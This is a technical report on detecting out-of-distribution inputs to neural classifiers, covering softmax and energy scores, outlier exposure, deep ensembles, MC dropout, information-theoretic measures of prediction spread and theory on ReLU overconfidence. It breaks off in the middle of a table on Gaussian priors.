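# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from the spread of predictions for a single input

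## The detection problem and the methods used for comparison

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs to a trained model that come from a different distribution than its training data. The problem is acute for ordinary classifiers, which must assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, call this failing silently and give the example of a diagnostic model that keeps issuing confident diagnoses for cases a human should handle.

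One way to detect out-of-distribution inputs is to obtain several predictions for the same input and see whether they differ. The predictions should agree when the training data determine the answer, but may diverge more when the input is unlike anything in the training data. Separately trained networks can supply these predictions, but each extra network requires a full round of training, so researchers have looked for ways to draw several predictions from a single network. Any such method has to compete with less demanding detectors, which need only one prediction, and with more demanding ones, which train several networks or use extra data.

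### Scores, thresholds and kinds of shift

A detector gives each input a numerical score and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to accept the input or flag it. In this report, a higher score means a more suspicious input, though papers differ on the sign. Whoever deploys the classifier can set the threshold using held-out in-distribution (ID) inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training data but were not used in training. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual choice as a threshold that accepts a large majority of these inputs, for instance 95%.

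This step uses no OOD inputs, because nobody knows in advance what will turn up in use. Detection is easier when the detector has been tuned on the same kind of outlier that appears in the test. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, declined to compare their results directly with two earlier methods because those methods had fitted parameters to each test set of anomalies.

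Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, set out the standard terms for the ways inputs can differ from the training data. A semantic shift brings in new classes, so that no available label is correct, as when a classifier with no airplane class is shown an airplane. A covariate shift changes the inputs but leaves their labels valid, as when noise is added to a photograph of a cat, or digits are typed where the training set had handwritten ones. Under semantic shift, near OOD inputs resemble the training data and far OOD inputs plainly do not. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested a classifier of apple-leaf diseases with flowers as near OOD inputs and cars and surface textures as far OOD inputs.

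The distinction matters because a system should raise an alarm for an airplane but should usually still label a slightly blurred cat "cat". For many uses, gaining alarms is not worth losing accuracy on blurred cats.

### Grading a detector

The two most common measures in the literature are AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and FPR@95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate). To see how they work, suppose a detector scores 20 ID inputs and 4 OOD inputs. Sixteen of the ID inputs get a score of 0.1, three get 0.4 and one gets 0.8. The OOD inputs get 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9.

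AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input. The 4 OOD and 20 ID inputs here form 80 pairs. The OOD input at 0.3 outranks 16 ID inputs, those at 0.5 and 0.6 outrank 19 each, and the one at 0.9 outranks all 20, so the OOD input scores higher in 74 of the 80 pairs and the AUROC is 0.925. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID inputs. Here that threshold accepts everything up to 0.4, including the OOD input at 0.3, so FPR@95 is 25%. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still accept a quarter of the OOD inputs at a threshold that someone might use.

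Papers define FPR95 in two ways. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses the definition above. Hendrycks and colleagues instead measure the share of ID inputs that are wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the invented case, the detector must catch all four OOD inputs to reach 95%. This requires flagging every input that scores 0.3 or higher, including 4 of the 20 ID inputs, so FPR95 becomes 20%. Values from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even when both are labelled FPR95 and concern the same training set.

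### Scores from a single forward pass

A forward pass is one run of an input through the network. In a classifier with $K$ classes it ends in $K$ real numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes for any input, including the airplane. Their entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how evenly they are spread. It is zero when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes have equal probability. For ten classes, $\log K$ is about 2.30.

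The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class, and treats a low value as a sign of an OOD input. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it but also gave a reason to distrust it. The exponential in the softmax grows so fast that modest differences between logits produce very unequal probabilities. In their experiment, a handwritten-digit classifier given random Gaussian noise had an average MSP of 91%. That number is useless as a measure of confidence, but detection only requires digits to score higher than noise. They tended to, and the AUROC for digits against noise was 0.90.

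Their other results show where the method is weaker. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), the AUROC against photographs of scenes was 0.95. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, it was 0.80 against tweets and only 0.61 against weblogs, which are closer to newspapers in style. However, the method requires nothing beyond ordinary training. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats it as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to surpass, and Li and colleagues still count it among the most competitive scores on newer benchmarks.

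Softmax does discard something. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the same top probability, 0.9995, as logits of 5, −3 and −4. The energy score of Liu and colleagues keeps the overall level. With the temperature, a scaling constant, set to 1, it is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

which comes to about −10 for the first set of logits and −5 for the second. Lower energy marks an input as more like the training data. The link between the two scores is exact: $\log \text{MSP} = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x)$. On ID inputs the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so adding them cancels part of the signal. In one pair of images that Liu and colleagues picked out, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from the SVHN dataset, the softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and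 −7.11.

They also argue that energy follows the density of the training data, since the usual training loss pushes energy down on training examples. This argument is loose, because the loss depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the loss. Low energy on familiar inputs is therefore a by-product of how training spreads the logits apart, and minimizing the loss does not require it.

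The measured gains are also uneven. Averaged over six OOD datasets, switching a CIFAR-10 network from MSP to energy cut FPR@95 from 51% to 33%, a large improvement from changing one formula. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets. On Shah's apple leaves the switch made little difference: AUROC went from 0.482 to 0.516 against cars and from 0.415 to 0.404 against flowers. The flower values are below 0.5, which means that the classifier was generally more confident about flowers than about the leaves it had trained on.

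### Training on outliers

MSP and energy take the classifier as they find it. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, changes the classifier by showing it examples of what it should be unsure about. One starts from a trained classifier, collects an auxiliary set of outliers with no labels, and continues training on both kinds of data with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

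The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction, and it is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and in nearly all the image experiments the extra training took 10 epochs (passes through the training data). At test time the detector is again MSP, which takes one forward pass.

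For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after the researchers removed all images that also appear in CIFAR. Average AUROC on unseen OOD datasets rose from 0.893 to 0.978. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and used a different outlier set, it rose from 0.649 to 0.922. Few changes to the scoring rule improve AUROC this much. Wan and colleagues, writing in 2026, still call methods of this family the most effective, but they object to the uniform target. They argue that if the known classes are cat, dog and truck, a school bus should stay closer to "truck" than to "cat", and forcing all three probabilities to be equal loses that relation.

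Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to their own score, with a loss that pushes the energy of ID inputs below one margin and that of outliers above another. On CIFAR-10, this lowered average FPR@95 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure.

The results depend heavily on which outliers are used. Using training images with added noise as outliers did not help the network detect new anomalies. A classifier for CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, hardly improved when its outliers came from CIFAR-10. Variety mattered more than quantity, and 50,000 images from the web collection worked nearly as well as the whole collection. Shah had only 1,600 outlier images for the apple-leaf classifier. They raised the AUROC against flowers from 0.415 to 0.826, but the false positive rate at the 95% setting was still 85%. Energy fine-tuning on the same images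 lowered it to 21%.

Outlier exposure can also lower classification accuracy, which detection scores do not measure. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 in two versions, one with the standard loss and one with outlier exposure, and averaged the main comparison over three random seeds. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six semantic-shift datasets. The exception was the handwritten digits of MNIST, which look nothing like the natural photographs used as outliers. They then measured classification accuracy under covariate shift, using two other collections of photographs of the same kinds of object and CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, fog and JPEG artefacts. Accuracy fell by over 10%. They attribute this to the extra loss, which rewards uncertainty over a wide range of inputs that can include a foggy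 picture of a truck.

It is unclear how general the drop in accuracy on corrupted ID inputs is, since the experiment used one architecture, one training set and one outlier collection. The evidence on clean ID inputs conflicts. Li and colleagues also report a significant loss of accuracy on these, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to keep the effect negligible, and Shah's balanced accuracy went from 0.934 to 0.936. The difference may come from the training schedule, since Li and colleagues trained for 100 epochs while Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned for 10. Stable accuracy on clean ID inputs would not rule out a drop on corrupted ones.

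### Several predictions for one input

Deep ensembles need no examples of outliers for training. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes training $M$ networks of the same design, with $M = 5$ as the default. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on the whole training set, shuffled differently. The method then runs every test input through all the networks and averages their probabilities. Adversarial training, which trains on slightly perturbed inputs, is an optional extra. Lakshminarayanan et al. found that random starts and random order made the networks varied enough. Results were worse with the older practice of training each network on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

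Monte Carlo (MC) dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step to reduce over-fitting, and is normally turned off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, use it to estimate uncertainty. The method leaves dropout on after training, passes the same input through the network repeatedly, and computes the average and spread of the predictions. The predictions differ somewhat because each pass uses a different random subset of units.

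The theoretical case for MC dropout is that a network with dropout before every weight layer is, according to Gal and Ghahramani's appendix, mathematically equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a known Bayesian model. A Bayesian model keeps a distribution over possible functions instead of the single function kept by ordinary training, so the variation between passes would represent uncertainty about which function is right. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues prefer a simpler interpretation, that MC dropout is an ensemble whose members share weights. They find this more plausible when nobody has tuned the dropout rate on the training data, because any sensible approximation to a Bayesian posterior has to depend on the data.

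"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" also compared deep ensembles with MC dropout. After training on handwritten digits, both methods gave low-entropy predictions on new digits. On images of letters, which belong to none of the ten classes, the entropy of the averaged prediction rose much faster with the number of ensemble members than with the number of dropout passes, and MC dropout still gave near-certain predictions for some letters. Training on house numbers and testing on CIFAR-10 produced the same pattern.

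This is good evidence that deep ensembles work as detectors, but weaker evidence that disagreement is the reason. The entropy of the averaged prediction is high both when the members contradict one another and when each is unsure by itself. Mutual information, the most used measure of spread, is meant to separate these two cases. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined a measure of disagreement, the summed divergence of each member's prediction from the average, but used it only to pick out images for inspection. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which is an OOD input but looks like a 1.

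| Method | Training | Forward passes per input | Outlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Ordinary training of one network | 1 | No |
| Energy score | Ordinary training of one network | 1 | No |
| Outlier exposure | Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on ID data and outliers together | 1 | Yes |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ complete trainings, often 5 | $M$ | No |
| MC dropout | One network, trained with dropout | As many as the user wants predictions | No |

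### Two separate questions

The table shows why a method that needs only one network and no outliers would be attractive. A deep ensemble multiplies the training computation, the memory and the computation per input by $M$. Training the networks in parallel saves time but not computation, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested looking into ensembles whose members share parameters. Outlier exposure takes little computation to run, but someone has to guess which kinds of unusual input will matter, when the task assumes that nobody knows this in advance. It also changes the classifier's predictions as well as its out-of-distribution scores.

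Such a method depends on two conditions that experiments can easily confuse. First, the spread of predictions must separate OOD from ID inputs better than a single softmax output does, at least when the predictions are as varied and as good as possible. Li and colleagues doubt this on principle, because uncertainty about which label to assign differs from uncertainty about where an input came from. Second, a single network must be able to supply predictions that differ on the right inputs, even though they all come from largely the same weights and the same training run.

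If the spread of a single-network method's predictions detects OOD inputs no better than MSP, disagreement may be of little use on that dataset, or the network may have produced the wrong kind of disagreement. Running a deep ensemble on the same data helps distinguish these explanations. The first becomes more likely if the ensemble's spread also fails, while success points to the second. A good result needs a separate check, because averaging several predictions can improve a detector even if it ignores how they differ.

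MC dropout is a baseline that newer single-network methods have to beat, and it is also an early single-network method itself, since all the spread in its predictions comes from one set of trained weights. Its overconfidence on the letters was thus the first sign that a single network's predictions can agree when they should not.

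## How the spread of predictions is measured

Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from disagreement requires a formula that turns several predictions into one number. Researchers use several such formulas, which can rank the same inputs differently. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) treat the choice of formula as separate from the choice of method that produces the predictions. The same formulas apply whether the predictions come from five networks or from five dropout passes.

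Let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be $M$ predictions for one input. Each is a list of probabilities over $K$ classes, and $p_{m,k}$ is the probability that prediction $m$ gives to class $k$. Their average is $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m$. Three invented cases with two classes and four predictions show how the formulas behave:

- Case A: all four predictions are (0.5, 0.5).
- Case B: two predictions are (0.99, 0.01) and two are (0.01, 0.99).
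- Case C: all four predictions are (0.99, 0.01).

The predictions differ from one another only in case B.

### Comparing labels and probabilities

The crudest measure takes the top class of each prediction and computes the share of predictions that depart from the most common label:

$$1 - \frac{1}{M}\max_k \#\{m : \arg\max_j p_{m,j} = k\}$$

The variation ratio, as usually defined, is 0.5 in case B. It would also be 0.5 if the predictions were (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), because it ignores confidence. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) uses the same name for $1 - \max_k \bar p_k$, one minus the MSP of the averaged prediction. That quantity is 0.5 in case A, where the predictions are identical, so it measures uncertainty rather than spread.

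Variance uses the probabilities themselves. It takes the variance of each class's probability across the predictions and averages over classes:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(p_{m,k}-\bar p_k\right)^2$$

The result is 0.24 in case B and 0 in the other two. Some papers average the standard deviations instead.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, propose the Predictive Diversity Score (PDS) alongside a method for training networks to disagree. It takes the highest probability that any prediction gives to each class:

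$$\text{PDS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_m p_{m,k}$$

If every prediction puts all its probability on one class, the sum equals the number of distinct labels predicted. The sum is always at least 1, and it equals 1 only when all the predictions are identical. Dividing the sum by 2, the number of classes, gives a PDS of 0.5 in cases A and C and 0.99 in case B. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Rubinstein and colleagues report values above 1, which are possible only if the sum is not divided by $K$. Omitting the division does not change how the score ranks inputs.

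Two measures of spread can diverge on the same predictions. In one experiment, five networks shared a frozen body and differed only in their last two layers. They produced an average of 1.05 distinct labels per image on ordinary ImageNet test images and 1.31 on photographs from iNaturalist, whose classes are not in ImageNet, but the undivided PDS was 1.10 on both. One possible explanation is that the predictions on iNaturalist were flatter, so small differences in probability were enough to change the top class.

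### Mutual information

Mutual information (MI) is the entropy of the averaged prediction, or total entropy, minus the mean entropy of the separate predictions, or average entropy:

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

With base-2 logarithms, entropy and MI are measured in bits. In case A both terms are 1 bit, so MI is 0. In case B the average prediction is again (0.5, 0.5), so total entropy is 1 bit, but each prediction has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, so MI is about 0.92 bits. In case C both terms are about 0.08 bits, so MI is 0.

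MI is also the mean divergence of the predictions from their average. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is $D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$, which is zero when they are the same. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m D(p_m\,\|\,\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_{m,k}\log p_{m,k} - \sum_k \bar p_k\log\bar p_k$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the average entropy, and the second term, including its sign, is the total entropy, so the two definitions always agree.

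Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, connect MI to variance. Replacing $\log p$ with $p - 1$ in the formula for MI gives the sum of the class variances. They suggest that this explains why variance often works well in practice. However, the replacement is accurate only for probabilities near 1, so predictions with the same variance can have different MI. For example, two predictions that give a class 0.4 and 0.6 have the same variance as two that give it 0.8 and 1.0, but MI is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.11 for the second.

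The choice of formula can affect results. Gal and colleagues used MC dropout to choose which handwritten digits a person should label next, and counted how many labelled images a classifier needed to reach 5% error. Choosing by MI took 335 images, choosing by the mean standard deviation took 695, and choosing at random took 835. The task differs from detecting OOD inputs, but the predictions came from the same kind of network and only the formula changed.

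### Comparing predictions in pairs

Expected pairwise KL divergence compares the predictions with each other and does without the average:

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} D(p_i\,\|\,p_j)$$

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) argue in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* that this quantity should replace MI. It equals MI plus the mean divergence in the other direction, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m D(\bar p\,\|\,p_m)$, so it is never smaller than MI. In case B, MI is 0.92 bits and the added term is 2.33 bits, for a total of 3.25 bits.

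The drawback of this extra sensitivity is that the KL divergence has no upper limit. If the 0.99 and 0.01 in case B become 0.9999 and 0.0001, MI rises from 0.92 to just under 1, while the pairwise measure doubles to 6.6. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a single class with a probability near zero can dominate the score. They describe a bounded alternative that replaces each KL divergence with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the mean divergence of two predictions from their midpoint. In case B, it is 0.46 bits. They don't claim it is the better detector, because that depends on the predictions and the kind of shift. In an ImageNet test by Schweighofer and colleagues, the advantage of pairwise KL over MI ranged from almost zero to 0.04 AUROC.

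| Measure | Case A: all undecided | Case B: confident and opposed | Case C: confident and agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Average entropy (bits) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| MI (bits) | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Share of differing labels | 0 (if ties always go to the same class) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Expected pairwise KL (bits) | 0 | 3.25 | 0 |
| PDS | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

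### The ceiling on mutual information

A detector that uses total entropy would flag cases A and B, and one that uses MI would flag only B. Neither would flag C. If an OOD input produces four confident and identical predictions, comparing them cannot reveal that the input is OOD. Smith and Gal point out that MI cannot exceed total entropy, so MI must be low when the average prediction is near-certain. The letters on which MC dropout was near-certain in the comparison by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues were therefore like case C.

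Case A illustrates a less obvious limit. Total entropy is at most $\log K$, and substituting this into the definition of MI gives

$$\text{MI} \le \log K - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

When every prediction is flat, the average entropy is $\log K$ and MI is zero. When the predictions are nearly flat, MI must be small. With ten classes, $\log K$ is 3.32 bits, so an input with an average entropy of 3 bits cannot have an MI above 0.32 bits. An ordinary photograph of a cat has an MI of 0.72 bits if four predictions assign probability 1 to "cat" and a fifth assigns probability 1 to "dog". A detector using MI therefore ranks the photograph as more suspicious than the input with nearly flat predictions.

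Nearly flat predictions can differ substantially and still get a low score. With four classes, the predictions (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) rank the classes in opposite orders, but their MI is only 0.15 bits. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) criticise MI for related reasons in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, and their work helped to motivate the pairwise measures. Pairwise comparison only partly solves the problem, since the expected pairwise KL for these two predictions is 0.33 bits, a tenth of its value in case B.

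The ceiling's effect on detection depends on how networks respond to unfamiliar inputs. If each prediction for an OOD input is confident in a different class, the ceiling hardly matters. If the predictions are mostly flat instead, entropy detects the input but MI misses it. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this to explain why MI did worse than the entropy of a single network on most of their ImageNet tests. MI has the advantage on ambiguous ID inputs, such as Smith and Gal's example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Good predictions for this digit are all split between the two classes, as in case A, so entropy would raise a false alarm and MI would not.

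### Why MI is read as epistemic uncertainty

Researchers often divide predictive uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The standard decomposition treats average entropy as the aleatoric part and mutual information as the epistemic part, which add up to total entropy.

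The argument for this is Bayesian. Suppose the networks' weights are drawn according to their probability given the training data. If we learned the right weights, the remaining uncertainty about the label would be the entropy of that one network's prediction. The expected value of this is the average entropy across networks, so MI is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning the weights. MI is symmetric, so Smith and Gal also describe it as the information that the true label would provide about the weights. In case B, learning the label would almost settle which pair of networks to believe. In case A, it would provide no information about the weights, because every network gave that label the same probability.

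This reading, unlike the arithmetic, requires the predictions to be draws from the Bayesian posterior and one of the candidate networks to be capable of representing the true probabilities. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, add that the training data must provide no further information about the label once the weights are known. Schweighofer and colleagues object that measuring divergence from the average treats the average as the truth. In case B, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which none of the networks predicts. Their pairwise measure instead treats each network in turn as possibly the right one.

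Wimmer and colleagues question whether MI measures ignorance. A common way to represent knowing nothing in a two-class problem is to treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible for the positive class. MI is then only 0.28 bits, and average entropy is 0.72 bits. MI reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the probability is known to be either exactly 0 or exactly 1, even though more is known in that case. They conclude that MI is closer to a measure of conflict. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, is more favourable to the epistemic reading and requires only that training respond to new data in an approximately Bayesian way.

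The split between MI and average entropy depends on the source of the predictions. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then tested them on irregular polygons. They took ten predictions from a deep ensemble and ten from a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of a single trained network and draws samples from it. Both methods gave higher total entropy on the polygons. With the Laplace approximation, almost all of the increase was in MI, while the ensemble's increase was divided between MI and average entropy. If MI measured only what the training data left unknown about a polygon, the two methods should have agreed more closely.

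Kirsch's work isolates the same dependence. If the four predictions of case B are split into two groups, each with one prediction from each side, and averaged within the groups, both groups predict (0.5, 0.5) and the MI between them is 0. Averaging has turned case B into case A without changing the underlying networks. Kirsch proves that MI between groups vanishes as the groups grow, and confirms this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups became larger, MI on house numbers collapsed and its AUROC as a detector slowly declined. A method that averages inside the network before it produces predictions could lose spread in the same way.

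A detector based on mutual information (MI) can work whether or not MI measures epistemic uncertainty. Xia and Bouganis leave epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty out of their analysis and treat MI as a measure of how diverse the predictions are. This is safer with a single network, where it is often unclear what distribution the predictions come from.

### How many predictions are needed

MI estimates from few predictions tend to be too low. Suppose each prediction is equally likely to be (0.99, 0.01) or (0.01, 0.99). The true MI is 0.92 bits. Two predictions match half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, so the average estimate is 0.46 bits. The average rises to 0.71 with four predictions and 0.76 with five. Chance misses are a bigger problem for a detector than this bias, which affects every input. Even with five predictions, one such input in 16 would get five matching predictions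 and look exactly like case C.

The number of predictions, $M$, also limits MI. Each prediction makes up a share $1/M$ of the average, so its divergence from the average is at most $\log M$, and so is MI. Five predictions give at most 2.32 bits, even with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Wimmer and colleagues note that the computation needed for training keeps most deep ensembles at five to ten members, which will tend to miss the less probable predictions, although the general pattern of their own results held when they varied the number.

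Scores computed from different numbers of predictions are therefore hard to compare, and differing conventions make it harder. Gillis and colleagues divide the pairwise sum by $M(M-1)$ instead of $M^2$, which excludes comparisons of each prediction with itself and raises the value in case B from 3.25 to 4.33 bits. Both divisors rank inputs the same way if $M$ is the same for every input. The number of comparisons in pairwise measures also grows with the square of $M$, from 25 per input for five networks to 10,000 for 100 dropout passes.

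Sampling error is the easier problem to fix, because an extra prediction takes much less compute from a single network than from an ensemble. But Gal and colleagues show that the MC dropout estimate converges to the mutual information under the dropout distribution, which only approximates the Bayesian posterior. If nearly every dropout pass gives the same confident prediction for an OOD input, more passes will only make the estimate of that small spread more precise.

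## What theory says about disagreement away from the training data

The case for treating disagreement as a warning rests on the intuition that training forces every network to fit the same examples, so their predictions should agree near those examples, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. A model with two weights, $f(x) = w_1 + w_2 x$, behaves this way. Suppose gradient descent trains it on one example, with input 0 and target 0. The prediction at 0 depends only on $w_1$, so training moves $w_1$ to 0 and leaves $w_2$ at its random starting value. After training, two copies that started with $w_2 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$ both predict 0 at the training input, but at $x = 3$ one predicts 3 and the other −3.

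Adding weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight towards zero, would remove the disagreement. It would eventually shrink $w_2$ to 0 in both copies, and they would then agree everywhere. The training example is the same with or without weight decay, so the data alone do not determine whether predictions diverge on unfamiliar inputs. The type of network, its built-in assumptions and the randomness of training also matter.

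### Piecewise linear networks

Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this structure to prove that softmax confidence can approach 1 arbitrarily far from the training data.

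The proof multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, moving it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha s_k + a_k$ for some slope $s_k$ and constant $a_k$. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others grows without limit, so the probability of that class tends to 1. With two classes whose slopes differ by 0.5 and whose constants are equal, the top probability is 0.62 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 20$.

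The result holds for almost every starting input, provided that no region gives two classes the same linear part, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Dividing the logits by a temperature only moves the effect further from the data. The energy score does not reliably help. If the largest slope is positive, energy falls without limit as the input moves away, so more distant inputs look more familiar. The problem comes from the architecture and does not affect all classifiers. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on training examples, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from those examples.

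Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested the idea on images by scaling up random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs had pixel values outside the allowed range, but after the researchers moved these values back into it, confidence was still above 95% for over 98% of the inputs.

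Real photographs gave less extreme results. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence was 0.80 on house numbers and 0.95 on its own test images, and the AUROC of MSP was 0.85. Natural OOD images therefore need not behave like the constructed inputs that the theorem describes.

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) ask whether using several ReLU networks together avoids the problem. They multiply one coordinate of the input by a growing factor and leave the others fixed. Each network divides the input space into its own regions, and the scaled input eventually stays in one region of each network. If a change in any coordinate changes every logit there, all the logits tend to plus or minus infinity and the softmax probabilities stop changing. They prove that under this condition four scores converge to fixed values: maximum softmax probability (MSP), the variance of the class probabilities,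 total entropy and mutual information (MI). The result covers both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo (MC) dropout.

Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores cannot reliably detect OOD inputs, but their theorem is weaker than that. It rules out spread that keeps growing with distance, but the fixed value that the spread approaches can still be high. Suppose each of five networks becomes certain of one class, as Ulmer and Cinà prove will happen if no two classes respond equally to the growing coordinate. Average entropy then tends to 0, and MI tends to the entropy of the networks' votes, which is 0 bits if they are unanimous, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

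Whether the networks disagree depends on the direction in which the input moves away from the training data. For example, if several linear classifiers in the plane have boundaries that cross at one point and differ in direction by at most 10 degrees, they disagree in at most 20 of the 360 degrees around that point, 10 on each side. In the other 94% of directions, they all agree at any distance. Varied training examples would make the boundaries more alike and shrink the region where the classifiers disagree.

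Ulmer and Cinà illustrate the theorem with two crescent-shaped clusters of points in the plane. A single network, MC dropout and a deep ensemble all produced large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were much less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. The comparison is only suggestive, because the deep ensemble used variance while MC dropout and the anchored ensemble used mutual information. Ulmer and Cinà also accept that detection could in principle succeed if the networks are varied enough.

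Letting one coordinate grow without limit models a hospital record with one extreme value better than it models an unusual photograph. The condition on the logits can also fail, as it did at 6.3% of the points in one of the paper's two-dimensional illustrations. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU that is common in language models.

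### The prior over functions

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that even exact Bayesian inference need not give high uncertainty on OOD inputs. Deep ensembles and MC dropout only approximate Bayesian inference, but the approximation may not be the only reason they fail to detect such inputs. Uncertainty on OOD inputs also depends on the prior, which is the distribution over possible functions before any data arrive. Inference favours the functions that fit the data, but how much those functions differ elsewhere depends on which functions the prior made plausible.

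A regression example with an exact solution makes the dependence visible. For a Gaussian prior in which $k(x, x')$ is the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$, one noisy observation at $x = 1$ leaves the variance

$$k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,1)^2}{k(1,1) + s^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise, here 0.01. The three priors below all have a variance of 1 at the training input before the observation.

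| Prior | Variance left at $x = 1$ (training input) | At $x = 0$ | At $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
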